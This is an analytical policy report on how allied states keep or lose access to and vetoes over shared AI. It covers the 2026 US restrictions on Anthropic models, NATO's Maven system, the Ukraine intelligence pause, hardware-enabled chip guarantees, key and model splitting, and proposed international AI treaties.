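There seems to be no public record of an agreement that entitled any ally to notice of these restrictions, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic itself had 90 minutes' notice in June. The G7 talks took place after the restrictions began, and Europe and Washington had not yet agreed on an agenda for their dialogue. Only the exporter could apply for a licence, so a foreign ministry that wanted Mythos 5 back had to rely on Anthropic to make its case. Allies had some warning that the United States might withhold access in this way, because it had suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine in 2025.

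| What Washington did | Who lost access abroad | What restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Required a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 June) | All foreign users, including allied governments | Anthropic's new filter and its promises to the US government |
| Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 (June) | Everyone outside a small group of partners | American approval for a broad launch, reported on 8 July |
| Asked for American review before British testing (reported in September) | AISI, at least for some models | A change of American policy after British lobbying |

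The British case comes closest to successful consultation. Ministers had personal contacts in Washington, and AISI's tests are useful to the American companies whose models it examines. Smaller allies with no comparable institute would have had less to offer. Even Britain announced no binding commitment on 12 October, so the next administration, or the same one a month later, could make the request again.

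A veto over how others use the models would not have stopped Washington from cutting off its own supply. A promise of long notice would be hard to get, since officials who believe a model is dangerous will want to act at once. A list of exempt allied bodies, agreed in advance, looks more realistic. Lutnick's letter of 26 June showed that Commerce could exempt more than 100 named institutions, and AISI or a national cyber-defence agency could have been on such a list from the first day.

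History suggests that a country gains more from being able to do without its ally than from having helped it. The Hindustan Times analysis compares the June order with the McMahon Act of 1946, in which Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain even though Britain had shared its early research during the war. Full cooperation resumed only after Britain had shown that it could build its own bomb. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment points out that the same route would be difficult with AI, because a government that withholds a model may also refuse to sell the chips needed to train a substitute.

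The next cut-off could last longer if it affects only foreigners. In June, American customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, and Rozenshtein expected the government to want a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. If it can tell Americans from foreigners, it could obey a similar order by disconnecting only foreigners, and Washington would face much less pressure at home to restore their access.

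## How do military and civilian settings differ once AI is shared?

When the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many foreign customers could switch to another model the same evening. An army that loses an ally's targeting software or satellite pictures during a battle may have no substitute. Armed forces therefore have good reason to insist on stronger rights than civilian users have. In older coalitions they often had such rights, because a government could order its own pilots not to fly. That protection weakens when allies share AI software that runs on someone else's computers.

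### What the allies share

NATO's Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines reports, pictures and sensor data from many older military systems on one map and uses AI to help staff find targets and plan operations. NATO completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a statement from NCIA, the agency that buys the alliance's computer systems. The allies agreed to buy from Palantir without inviting rival bids, and the procurement took only six months (Rozouvan, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, 2025). The system became fully operational in June 2026 and has more than 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

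Colonel Arnel David, the American who directs NATO's Maven programme, says that NATO owns the system and runs it on its own servers in its own data centres (Rozouvan 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). He told SIGNAL Media that NATO also controls every software update, and a Palantir employee said that NATO staff operate the system. These claims come from the people who run and sell Maven, and NATO does not seem to have published the contract. If they are accurate, nobody in Washington could switch Maven off by closing an account, as happened with Fable 5.

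Maven would still become outdated without its supplier. David has also said that Palantir's engineers provide the software and system models, so NATO can probably decide when to install updates but cannot write them itself. The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says* relays an interview in which Admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander, saw no viable European alternative yet. The Dutch parliament wants one within two years, and France has tested its own system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). German officials apparently worry that Arcadia would only replace one dependency with another, according to leaked German notes described in TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*, though TNW had not seen the notes.

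Any ally could have blocked the purchase, because NATO decides by consensus. Stopping the system now would take another consensus decision, so one member probably cannot do it alone.

Member states have more control over their data. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the programme's head of AI, told SIGNAL Media that a state can mark a picture "not for targeting", and that his team can then tag the file to keep it off the screens where staff choose targets. The tag is a national caveat applied in software. If it had been available and reliable, Germany could have shared the reconnaissance pictures it held back in Afghanistan and ruled out only the use it objected to.

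The tag has two weaknesses. NATO staff write the rules that enforce it, so the state that supplied the picture has to trust them or ask to see the system's records. The tag also covers only the picture, not the reports written from it. Suppose Westland supplies a photograph of a bridge and marks it "not for targeting". A planner working on evacuation routes sees the photograph and mentions the bridge's cracked pier in a report. Lubecke says the protections are cryptographically bound to each piece of data, which makes it hard to strip the tag from the photograph. But the report is a new piece of data, and unless the software passes the tag on, anyone choosing targets can read about the crack. An AI model that summarises hundreds of documents would create this problem on a much larger scale.

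A second arrangement falls under AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Its second "pillar" aims at "the near-term delivery of advanced capabilities", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026). In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced common AI algorithms for the P-8A, the submarine-hunting patrol aircraft that all three countries fly. The algorithms let each country process sound from its own and the other two countries' sonobuoys, which are floating microphones that crews drop into the sea.

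Each country flies its own P-8As, so an algorithm installed on board should keep working after a dispute. Its accuracy would gradually decline as submarines became quieter and the partners stopped sharing new recordings. The three governments do not seem to have said publicly who trains the algorithms, who approves changes, or whether a country that left could stop the others from using algorithms trained on its recordings.

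The AUKUS allies have no comparable access to American government computing. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which links the Department of Energy's supercomputers for AI research. Sofi (2026) points out in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* that the department signed agreements with 24 organisations that December, all of them American. The president's order mentions foreign partners only in a vague sentence about exploring collaboration. No ally's application is on record, so this does not prove that Washington turned one down, but an ally that wanted time on these machines would have no procedure to follow.

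Sofi wants Congress to create an arrangement that would let Australia train a model on its own recordings of submarines. The agreement would keep the model under Australian control and bar the United States from using it unilaterally. American laboratories would still operate the machines, though, so Australia would have trouble detecting whether anyone had copied the weights. Sofi calls the barrier political rather than technical, but he also lists as an obstacle that the two countries do not recognise each other's security clearances.

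### Six days without American intelligence

Ukraine has already lost military information of the kind that such systems depend on. According to press accounts at the time, Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, quarrelled on television on 28 February 2025. The United States paused weapons deliveries on 3 March, and on 5 March American officials confirmed that they had also paused intelligence sharing. Two days later the satellite company Maxar said that the government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a federal website for commercial satellite pictures. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States restored both weapons and intelligence.

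During the pause, Ukrainian crews still had their weapons but lost some of the information they used to aim them. Reports differed on whether warnings of incoming missiles also stopped. That week, Russian troops retook much of the ground Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, but their offensive was already going well, so it is hard to say how much the pause contributed. France said it would keep sharing its own intelligence, which could have filled only part of the gap.

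The pause lasted about a third as long as the public's loss of access to Fable 5, but a week matters much more to an army under attack than to most companies. No foreign customer had to change its policy to get Fable 5 back, whereas Ukraine regained its intelligence on the day it accepted a ceasefire proposal, although Zelensky had previously insisted on security guarantees first. The bargaining model predicts that a state with such a bad fallback will accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

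Other European governments depend on the same supplier. Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (June 2025) also calls such heavy reliance on American data-sharing infrastructure risky, but considers a NATO-wide approach the only viable option for now. Keeping Maven on NATO servers removes the risk that somebody closes an account, but the software still needs pictures from American satellites to be useful.

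### A radar plane with a filter

Australia's experience in the war with Iran suggests how much control a state keeps when its own people run the equipment. On 10 March 2026 the Australian government announced that it would send a Wedgetail radar plane to protect the Gulf states for an initial four weeks. The Prime Minister's statement, *Australia to provide defensive military assistance to Gulf*, ruled out offensive action against Iran. Critics doubted that this limit could hold. Strategic Analysis Australia's *With the Wedgetail deployment, Australia is now part of the Iran War* argued that giving the Emirates only defensive information would be very unusual and would obviously annoy Australia's partners.

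Greene reports in *Defence Minister concedes Australian surveillance plane is feeding intelligence* that the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the plane's information went through the air operations centre in Qatar, from which the United States was also coordinating strikes on Iran. When reporters asked whether anything could "ringfence" the data from those strikes, he repeated that the plane was there to defend the Gulf.

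On 9 April the chief of the defence force, Admiral David Johnston, was more specific. Rintoul's *Defence Chief says Australia could ‘absolutely’ send ships to Middle East* quotes him as saying that the plane's operators "determine what information leaves the platform". They filter data from the radar and other sensors before it enters the wider air operations system. AVbrief's *Australia’s E-7A* cites a Reuters report from the same day that Australia was taking steps to keep its intelligence from supporting offensive operations.

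A senior official has confirmed on the record that the filter exists, although nobody outside the armed forces has checked how well it works. Its basic limit is that Australia cannot take back information it has already sent to Qatar. The filter also cannot fully separate information useful for defence from information useful for attack. The crew could leave a missile's launch site out of its warning, but an analyst with several reports of the missile's position and speed could still work out where it was launched.

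Australia can also lend the plane to another coalition. It later planned to send the Wedgetail back to the region for a mission led by Britain and France to help ships pass through the Strait of Hormuz, according to SBS's *Australian Wedgetail spy aircraft to return to the Middle East*.

Staff working on somebody else's equipment have much less power. SBS's *PM confirms ADF links to conflict amid fresh flights to Australia* reported that an American submarine with three Australians on board sank an Iranian warship during the same war. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said they took no part in offensive action. According to talking points that the Australian Department of Defence (2026) released under freedom of information law, Australians on exchange must stop any task that breaks Australian rules. The three sailors could stand aside, but the Americans could still fire without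 their consent. Germany had the same problem in 2011, when NATO's AWACS planes flew over Libya without their German crew members.

### The step that nobody at home can see

Suppose Westland and Northland fight together and share a targeting system that runs in Northland:

1. A Westland drone crew films a warehouse.
2. The crew sends the film to Northland with a tag that limits its use.
3. Northland's AI system combines the film with intercepted phone calls and satellite pictures, and ranks the warehouse as a likely weapons store.
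4. A Northland commander decides to strike.
5. An aircraft from one of the two countries carries out the attack.

Westland has strong rights over the first two steps, because its own people hold the camera and write the tag. It also has a red card at the last step if the aircraft is its own. It has no rights over the third step, where the software combines separate pieces of information into a target and where most mistakes about what the warehouse is would happen.

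The third step also weakens the red card at the fifth. A Westland officer who receives the finished proposal may see only a location and a confidence score. The Dutch officers in Qatar had a similar problem in 2015, though they could ask how many separate sources an analyst had used. If an AI system counted one rumour repeated in three reports as three sources, it might produce a convincing score that the officer could not question in the time available.

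A shared system could instead give the officer more information. David says that Maven controls access according to each person's identity and need to know. NATO could therefore let a red card holder open the pictures and reports behind a proposed target, where the Dutch once had to read over American shoulders. The same controls could also hide those files without the officer knowing they exist. What the officer sees would depend largely on the permissions that administrators set, so a government negotiating over shared targeting software should care about those permissions at least as much as about its formal right to refuse.

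### Comparing the two settings

The table separates military assets that a state operates itself from military AI that an ally runs, because the two have little in common.

| | Military, with the state's own crew | Military AI that an ally runs | Shared civilian computing and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the state take its contribution home? | Yes, often within days | It can stop sending data but cannot recall what it has sent | Rarely, once it has paid for a share of a machine |
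| Time to decide | Minutes to days | Possibly seconds | Months for purchases and exports, but almost none for everyday jobs |
| Secrecy | The crew knows its own task but may not see all the intelligence | The state may see neither the task nor the record of it | Hours of use may appear in accounts, while the content of jobs usually does not |
| Responsibility for force | Direct | Mostly for knowingly helping | Seldom arises |
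| Price of refusing | Resentment and less influence | Possible loss of intelligence in wartime | Lost sales, money or access to the next machine |
| Known refusals | Many accounts but no total | No public case by a dependent state | Several public export refusals |

Speed may change military rights more than anything else in the table. SIGNAL Media cites reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. An ally that spent ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets would have needed about 167 hours of work, or 21 officers in eight-hour shifts to finish within a day. A state that checks only its own aircraft's targets would need far fewer officers, so a red card could still work at this pace if governments paid for enough staff.

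Lubecke wants to go faster still. He says machines must communicate directly with one another, and that "the human can only get involved when they have to". A national officer could not refuse individual tasks in such a system, so the state would have to write its limits into the software beforehand. The software could apply those limits in milliseconds but could not adapt them to a situation that nobody foresaw. Commanders in Afghanistan already complained that caveats were too rigid, even though a colonel there could phone his government about them.

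Legal responsibility gives states a reason to keep vetoes in military settings, and civilian partners mostly lack this reason. Under international law, a state is normally responsible for what its armed forces do, even under a foreign commander, unless it hands them over completely to another state or, in some cases, to an international organisation. Goddard (2017), in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, explains that a complete handover almost never happens between states, because governments keep the right to withdraw their forces or veto particular activities.

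In *Jaloud v. Netherlands* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held the Netherlands responsible for its soldiers in Iraq, although they took daily orders from a British headquarters. One of the court's reasons was that the Dutch had kept control of their own rules on the use of force. A government that keeps a veto therefore finds it harder to blame its ally when something goes wrong. Goddard also describes an exception, a 2007 ruling on Kosovo in which the same court attributed detentions by NATO-led troops to the United Nations, which had authorised the mission. Many lawyers criticised that decision.

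If a Dutch aircraft bombs the wrong house because Maven proposed it, the Netherlands will have a hard time blaming the software. If an American aircraft bombs the house using a Dutch photograph, the Netherlands would at most be responsible for knowingly assisting. A "not for targeting" tag on the photograph could help show that the Netherlands had not agreed to assist. Allies also have different obligations. Britain has joined the treaty banning cluster munitions and the United States has not, so software that suggests weapons would need separate rules for each country.

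A Norwegian university that trains a language model in Finland faces no such legal risk. This may be one reason EuroHPC's members accepted so little say over one another's projects. Disputes over civilian sharing mostly concern money, access and security of supply. The clearest civilian vetoes, such as those over uranium or the re-export of ammunition, cover goods that could be used in war.

The consequences of refusing are harder to compare across military and civilian settings, because an ally can retaliate in one field for a refusal in another. When the Pentagon began a review of AUKUS in 2025, Australians feared that Washington would use the pact to force them to spend more on defence, according to CSIS's *The AUKUS Inflection*. Civilian cut-offs can also affect defence relations. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI* argues that the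 loss of Mythos in June 2026 raised doubts about the United States as a security partner as well as a supplier. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* proposes that Australia use both fields in bargaining, by offering sites for training American models, which would relieve the American power grid, and by citing the alliance as a reason for better access.

Military rights are stronger than civilian ones, as expected, where a state's own people do the work and would be hard to replace. The Wedgetail's crew could limit what the United States received, while no civilian user of Fable 5 had anything to withhold. But Ukraine in 2025, though at war, was about as exposed to a cutoff as Anthropic's foreign customers were a year later. In the public record, suppliers have cut access to shared AI or the data that feeds it several times, but no dependent ally seems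 to have stopped a supplier from using a shared AI system. That record is short because Maven became fully operational only in June 2026, and a refusal inside NATO would probably stay secret.

Large military buyers also dislike vetoes held by others. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on its use of Claude, and the US government has since proposed contract terms that would let it use all the AI tools it buys however it chooses, according to Mondaq. A government that insists on this with its own suppliers is unlikely to let a small ally restrict its targeting software.

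### When civilian machines do military work

One data centre can serve both military and civilian users. EuroHPC's supercomputers mainly serve researchers and companies, but the EU may claim computing time on them for its own security and defence. The US Department of Energy's supercomputers are used for both civilian science and work on nuclear weapons. Opening the Northland data centre to Northland's army would create a new danger for Westland, even if Westland's flood forecasts ran as before.

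Under the laws of war, a civilian building becomes a lawful target when its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The rule sets no minimum share of military use, so a data centre that used 5% of its computing time to choose targets could qualify. One that had trained a military model a year earlier and now ran only weather forecasts probably would not. An attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians. Defense.info argues that putting commercial and military work in one building has therefore become a liability, and notes that power grids are not designed for the sudden loss of a very large facility. Moving the army's chips to a separate room would help little, because both rooms would probably depend on the same power and cooling.

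Westland would also learn less about how the machine was used. Northland could leave military jobs out of the usage reports that partners receive, or give only their total. It might restrict parts of the building to staff with a Northland security clearance. A Westland engineer who used to be able to reach every rack would then lose access to the ones that worried Westland most.

The space station partners limited this problem by letting each one judge the uses of its own laboratory. A supercomputer has no such boundary, since the same chips can run a flood model in the morning and a targeting model in the afternoon. States sharing a supercomputer could each have their own racks, but they would lose some of the benefit of sharing, because a large training run needs thousands of chips at once.

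Barring an army from shared computers would not stop it from using a model whose weights are published. NATO's Maven runs models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Meta's standard licence rules out most military uses, but press accounts say the company made an exception for NATO in 2025, and only Meta had to agree. If Westland and its partners published the weights of their flood model, Northland's army could download them and adapt the model on its own computers without using the shared data centre.

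## Can a veto be built into chips, models or a founding agreement?

To keep a veto over the use of their flood model, Westland and its partners must lock the weights or the chips so that Northland cannot unlock them alone. According to the standard histories, the American Thor nuclear missiles based in England from 1958 to 1963 had a similar lock. Firing one required two keys, one held by a British officer and one by an American. Some researchers now want to build a lock like this into AI chips.

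### Chips that wait for signatures

The fullest design is in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. The paper proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller chip, the *guarantee processor*. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which can check it against a set of rules, encrypt it or stop the work. The chip's owner or a group of states could set the rules.

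Suppose that nine states share a data centre whose chips need approval for any training run above an agreed size. Put together, the functions in the report would work roughly like this:

1. Northland describes the run it wants, including the training code and the number of calculations it will use.
2. Each partner reads the description. A government that agrees signs it with a *private key*, a secret number that produces a signature nobody else can forge.
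3. The guarantee processors compare the signatures with the partners' *public keys*, which the factory stored in them during assembly. If enough signatures match, the run starts.
4. The processors count the calculations, add up the totals across all the chips, and stop the run if it passes the limit.
5. When training ends, the processors encrypt the weights before they leave the chips, so that only chips on an approved list can read them.

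If somebody opens the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets, including the key it uses to authenticate its reports. It can also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the engineering volume of the same project, explains that an enclosure showing signs of tampering is enough for partners who only want to check what a chip has done. A veto has to control what the chip does next, so it requires a harder-to-build enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can get round the rules.

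In the four-part test for an effective refusal, such chips would help most with timing and means. Northland could not start a large run without asking, and a partner's silence would count as a refusal. The chips would help much less with knowledge. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for security holes in software. The chip cannot tell whether the user means to repair the holes or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that a chip could reliably tell whether it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone carried parcels or bombs.

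Westland could therefore build into the chips a veto over training very large models, since the size of such a training run makes it easy to recognise. It could not rely on the chips to enforce its ban on choosing targets, because a request to rank warehouses may look much like a request to rank flood defences.

### How many states must agree?

The nine partners also have to decide how many signatures a run needs. Under *k-of-n approval*, an action needs the consent of at least k of n parties, so blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. If a run needs seven signatures out of nine and two states refuse, the other seven are enough for it to go ahead.

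If each state approves 90% of proposals, independently of the others, about 95% of proposals pass under a seven-of-nine rule. All nine states approve 38.7% of proposals, exactly eight approve 38.7%, and exactly seven approve 17.2%. The table compares this with other thresholds.

| Signatures needed out of nine | Proposals that pass | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 39% | 1 |
| 8 | 77% | 2 |
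| 7 | 95% | 3 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from nine to seven lets more than twice as many proposals pass, but no state can then block one alone. If Westland refuses under the seven-of-nine rule, the proposal fails when at least two of the other eight also refuse, which happens about 19% of the time. If Westland approves, the proposal fails about 4% of the time. Westland's choice therefore changes the chance of failure by 15 percentage points, compared with 43 under unanimity.

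Allied governments rarely decide independently, because they read similar intelligence and talk to one another. If all nine always voted the same way, every rule in the table would pass 90% of proposals. Among close allies, unanimity would therefore probably pass more than 39% of proposals. But Westland wants a veto mainly for when it disagrees with everyone else, and a seven-of-nine rule would not let it block a proposal alone.

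A threshold below n also lets a majority act against a member. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a coalition that rewrites the rules to slow down a type of chip or model that one state relies on, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. They expect major states to demand that every rule change require their signature. Smaller states could act together as one signatory, but Westland would then have to persuade its group before it could block anything.

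The threshold also determines how well the system handles lost and stolen keys. Under unanimity, one government losing its private key would block every new run. If only seven of nine governments must approve, new runs can still go ahead after two keys are lost, and a spy would have to steal seven keys to forge an approval.

### When permission runs out

Chips need new software as AI changes and as engineers find faults in the locks. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each update expire after a fixed time, such as three months. The guarantee processor would then stop the chip until its owner installs the next update. This keeps everybody on the same rules, but it could leave a state much more exposed to being cut off.

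In the earlier example, Westland was safe because its chips would last longer than the eighteen months it takes for new ones to arrive. If the same chips stopped after three months without a fresh signature, Westland would lose its service for fifteen months.

An approver could also threaten not to sign the next update unless the others made concessions. Aarne and Petrie would counter this by letting some fraction of the approvers extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough for an extension, though, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needed two of three approvers, any two could demand concessions from the third by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key in a sealed device that numbers every update, so that no government could sign two conflicting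 ones, but they leave the details to further research.

Their other safeguard is a *baseline ruleset*, a restrictive set of rules that a chip returns to when its current permission expires. The baseline would always allow sufficiently small computations, whatever the approvers wanted, and Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. A state that lost a seven-of-nine vote could refuse the new rules and fall back on the baseline.

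A baseline that kept Westland's flood forecasts running would improve its fall-back in the earlier bargaining model and help it hold out in a dispute. It would help less with frontier models, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. They also think a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions. The first locked chips might therefore have expiring permissions without the baseline that makes them tolerable, in which case a small state would be better off with ordinary chips.

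A different safeguard would be a rule that updates can only loosen the restrictions. Owners could then ignore any update that left them worse off, so nobody could tighten the controls on Westland after it had paid. But the partners could not add a restriction after discovering a new danger, or force anyone to fix a security flaw.

### Locking or splitting the weights

Chips that run only with the required signatures protect little if someone can read the finished weights elsewhere. Encrypted weights are useless without the key, and the partners can divide the key so that none of them holds all of it. This way of dividing a key is usually credited to the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who published it in 1979.

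Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three partners should be able to recover it. A trusted device picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x. It gives Westland the point (1, 11), Eastland (2, 15) and Northland (3, 19). Two points determine a line, so Westland and Northland can work out that y rises by 8 as x rises by 2, trace the line back to the axis and find 7. A partner with only one point can draw a line from it to any key. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so one share reveals nothing about the key. If k partners must cooperate, the line becomes a curve that takes k points to determine.

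Dividing the key gives each necessary partner a veto over only the first decryption. If Westland and Northland combine their shares on an ordinary computer in Northland, Northland can keep the key or save the readable weights. To require consent each time, the partners would have to send their shares into a sealed chip that decrypts the model, does the agreed job and erases the key. A shared key therefore needs the same tamper-proof hardware as a signed training run.

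Another approach is to divide the model itself. In the 2018 DeepMind paper *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic and colleagues proposed giving each party a different part of a neural network. A network processes information in layers, so Westland might hold the first third, Eastland the middle and Northland the end. Westland's computers would process a question and send the intermediate numbers to Eastland, which would pass its own results to Northland, which would produce the answer. Any partner could block a use by switching off its part.

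The security of this scheme depends on how hard it is to rebuild a missing part. A partner that has the training data and two-thirds of the network could try to train a replacement for the rest, perhaps for much less than a new model would cost. Martic and colleagues tested this on networks that classify images or play games, and found that the difficulty depended less on the size of the missing part than on its type and position. They concluded that splitting might work in some settings where training is very expensive.

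Splitting a model between partners also makes the service less reliable. If each of three partners' parts were available 99% of the time, with independent failures, the whole model would work only 97% of the time, with about 11 days of interruption a year. Training across borders would also be slow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread across separate machines. No government seems to have announced a shared model of this kind.

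### What exists, and what is still a plan

Computer security already uses some of these parts, but nobody seems to have combined them into a system that gives several governments a veto over AI.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Approval by several key holders | In use elsewhere. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, needs three of seven appointed officers to unlock its main signing key. |
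| Confidential computing, which encrypts data while a chip works on it and lets the chip prove how it is configured | On sale. In April 2025 the version for AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. |
| Open designs for security processors, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra | Existing designs that engineers would have to adapt |
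| Model splitting | Laboratory experiments from 2018 |
| Tamper-proof enclosures made for AI chips | Proposed, with no suitable standard in 2025 |
| Chips that enforce rules signed by several states | Proposed |

The descriptions of AI hardware are from Petrie and colleagues in April 2025, so commercial products have probably improved since. They think some version of their design is feasible but that a secure one could take several years. They expect early systems to rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras.

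They also hoped that American export rules would create a market for secure chips. In January 2025 Washington announced a framework that would have required some foreign data centres to protect model weights with extensive security measures, but the Commerce Department dropped it that May, according to press accounts. Companies still want to protect their models from theft, which gives them a reason to build locks that they control, but not to share the keys with a foreign government.

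### Ways around the lock

The most serious failure is a copy of the weights outside the locked chips. Aarne and Petrie note that training a forbidden model requires tampering with many chips, while stealing a finished model may require tampering with only one.

Factory checks would work far better against an attacker who tampered with many devices than against one who tampered with a single device. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one device in 1,000. If an attacker had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. If the attacker had tampered with only one, the chance would be 0.1%. If the model's weights leaked from that device, Northland could run the model on ordinary chips, and no later refusal by Westland would have any effect.

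The chip maker is the next weak point, because it or its government could keep a master key or hide a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards in this way. They suggest an open design with a justification for every choice, examined by experts from all sides. Another option is to put two guarantee processors in each device, one from each of two rival blocs, and lock the device if their results differ. They think this could be worthwhile even if it raised the cost of the security parts from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

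Rival processors would reassure the United States and China about each other, but they would do less to reassure an American ally worried about Washington, because the half of the device made by the ally's own bloc would be American. A third country can trust the device only as long as the two blocs do not collude against it, which seems a reasonable assumption for most purposes.

Millions of AI chips without guarantee processors are already in use, and a state could use them to get around a chip-based veto. A state that makes its own chips could also go back to making unlocked ones. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their system could not bind such a state permanently. It could bind a state without chip factories much more tightly, so the same contract would constrain Westland more than the United States.

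A veto over use does not secure supply either, but partners could help secure it by using the same hardware differently. Petrie and colleagues describe "irrevocable private black box access", in which a developer sends its encrypted model to sealed chips in another state. The receiving state can use the model but cannot copy it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see that state's questions or take the model back.

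This is the most attractive idea in the report for a state that fears a cut-off, and it might reassure a supplier that fears theft. It would work only if the chips needed no renewed permission from the supplier. If the weights open only on particular chips, Westland loses the model when those chips fail, unless the agreement already lets it move the model to replacements. The US government would also have to allow the export of the weights.

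### What members get under the proposals

Hardware can enforce only what the partners have agreed, and most plans for joint AI projects say little about who may refuse what.

Abecassis and colleagues promise members "collective governance" but set no voting rule. They want fast decisions and say long searches for consensus slowed some earlier joint projects. They prefer appointed leaders who can act on their own under the members' oversight, which leaves little room for individual vetoes. The project would have only a few core facilities, so most members would host none. A small member would depend on its licence to use the models. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that licensing rights could be equal for all members or grow with their contributions. The founders would have to decide whether a member that leaves keeps its licence.

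Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a more centralised plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. A single, highly secure facility, possibly in a neutral country such as Singapore, would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban large training runs on their own territory, restrict chip exports to non-members, and in return share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries. Many states would take part in the ban but few in the most advanced research, and the facility would vet its findings before sharing them even with members. The plan contains no voting, veto or withdrawal rules. An ordinary member would therefore give up the right to build its own frontier model without any stated power over the only project that could build one. A state that left would presumably keep the discoveries it had already received, but it would face the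 chip restrictions.

Belfield is more explicit that the United States would be in charge. He proposes a partnership in which American allies and companies help pay for training frontier models on clusters in the United States. He considers decisions by consensus, simple majority and votes weighted by funding, and expects Washington to reject all three because it might be outvoted or blocked. Allies would instead have consultation rights. They could also withdraw, which he regards as a real constraint on Washington because the United States needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and allied money.

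The threat to withdraw is strongest for an ally that supplies something the project needs every month, and weak for one that has already paid for a share of an American data centre. The F-35 fighter programme, Belfield's own model for the partnership, shows this risk. According to press accounts, the United States expelled Turkey in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion and took none of its aircraft home.

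Belfield offers two ways to share the finished model. Users in member states could reach it over a network, but this hosted access would carry the same risk of a switch-off as Claude Fable 5. Or the project could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member state, which inspectors would monitor to prevent copying. An ally that fears a cut-off should much prefer the transfer of weights. Belfield wrote in September 2024, before Washington's restrictions of 2026 gave allies a stronger reason to insist on it.

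### Two states with a veto over everyone

The clearest vetoes are in a draft treaty that aims to stop most frontier training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the treaty to delay AI that far surpasses people until researchers know how to make it safe. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. The Council could admit more members and invite other states to join its debates without a vote.

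The treaty would sort training runs by the number of calculations they use:

- Above 10^24, it bans them.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a run needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site.
- Below 10^22, no approval is necessary. A run of 10^22 would keep 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for about a week.

Training a mid-sized language model requires approval from both the United States and China (two-of-two approval), and the other members have no vote. If a Norwegian university wanted to train such a model in Finland, an American or a Chinese official could stop it, and neither Norway nor Finland could overrule them. Norway could not stop a Chinese training run of similar size.

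The effect of a veto also depends on the default. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. A single refusal in the Council would then restore the looser limit, even if every other government preferred the stricter one.

Developers would keep their existing models and could still use them, though the technical body could demand copies of models from the monitored range. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. A state that left the treaty would lose that right, which would hurt any country that buys its chips abroad.

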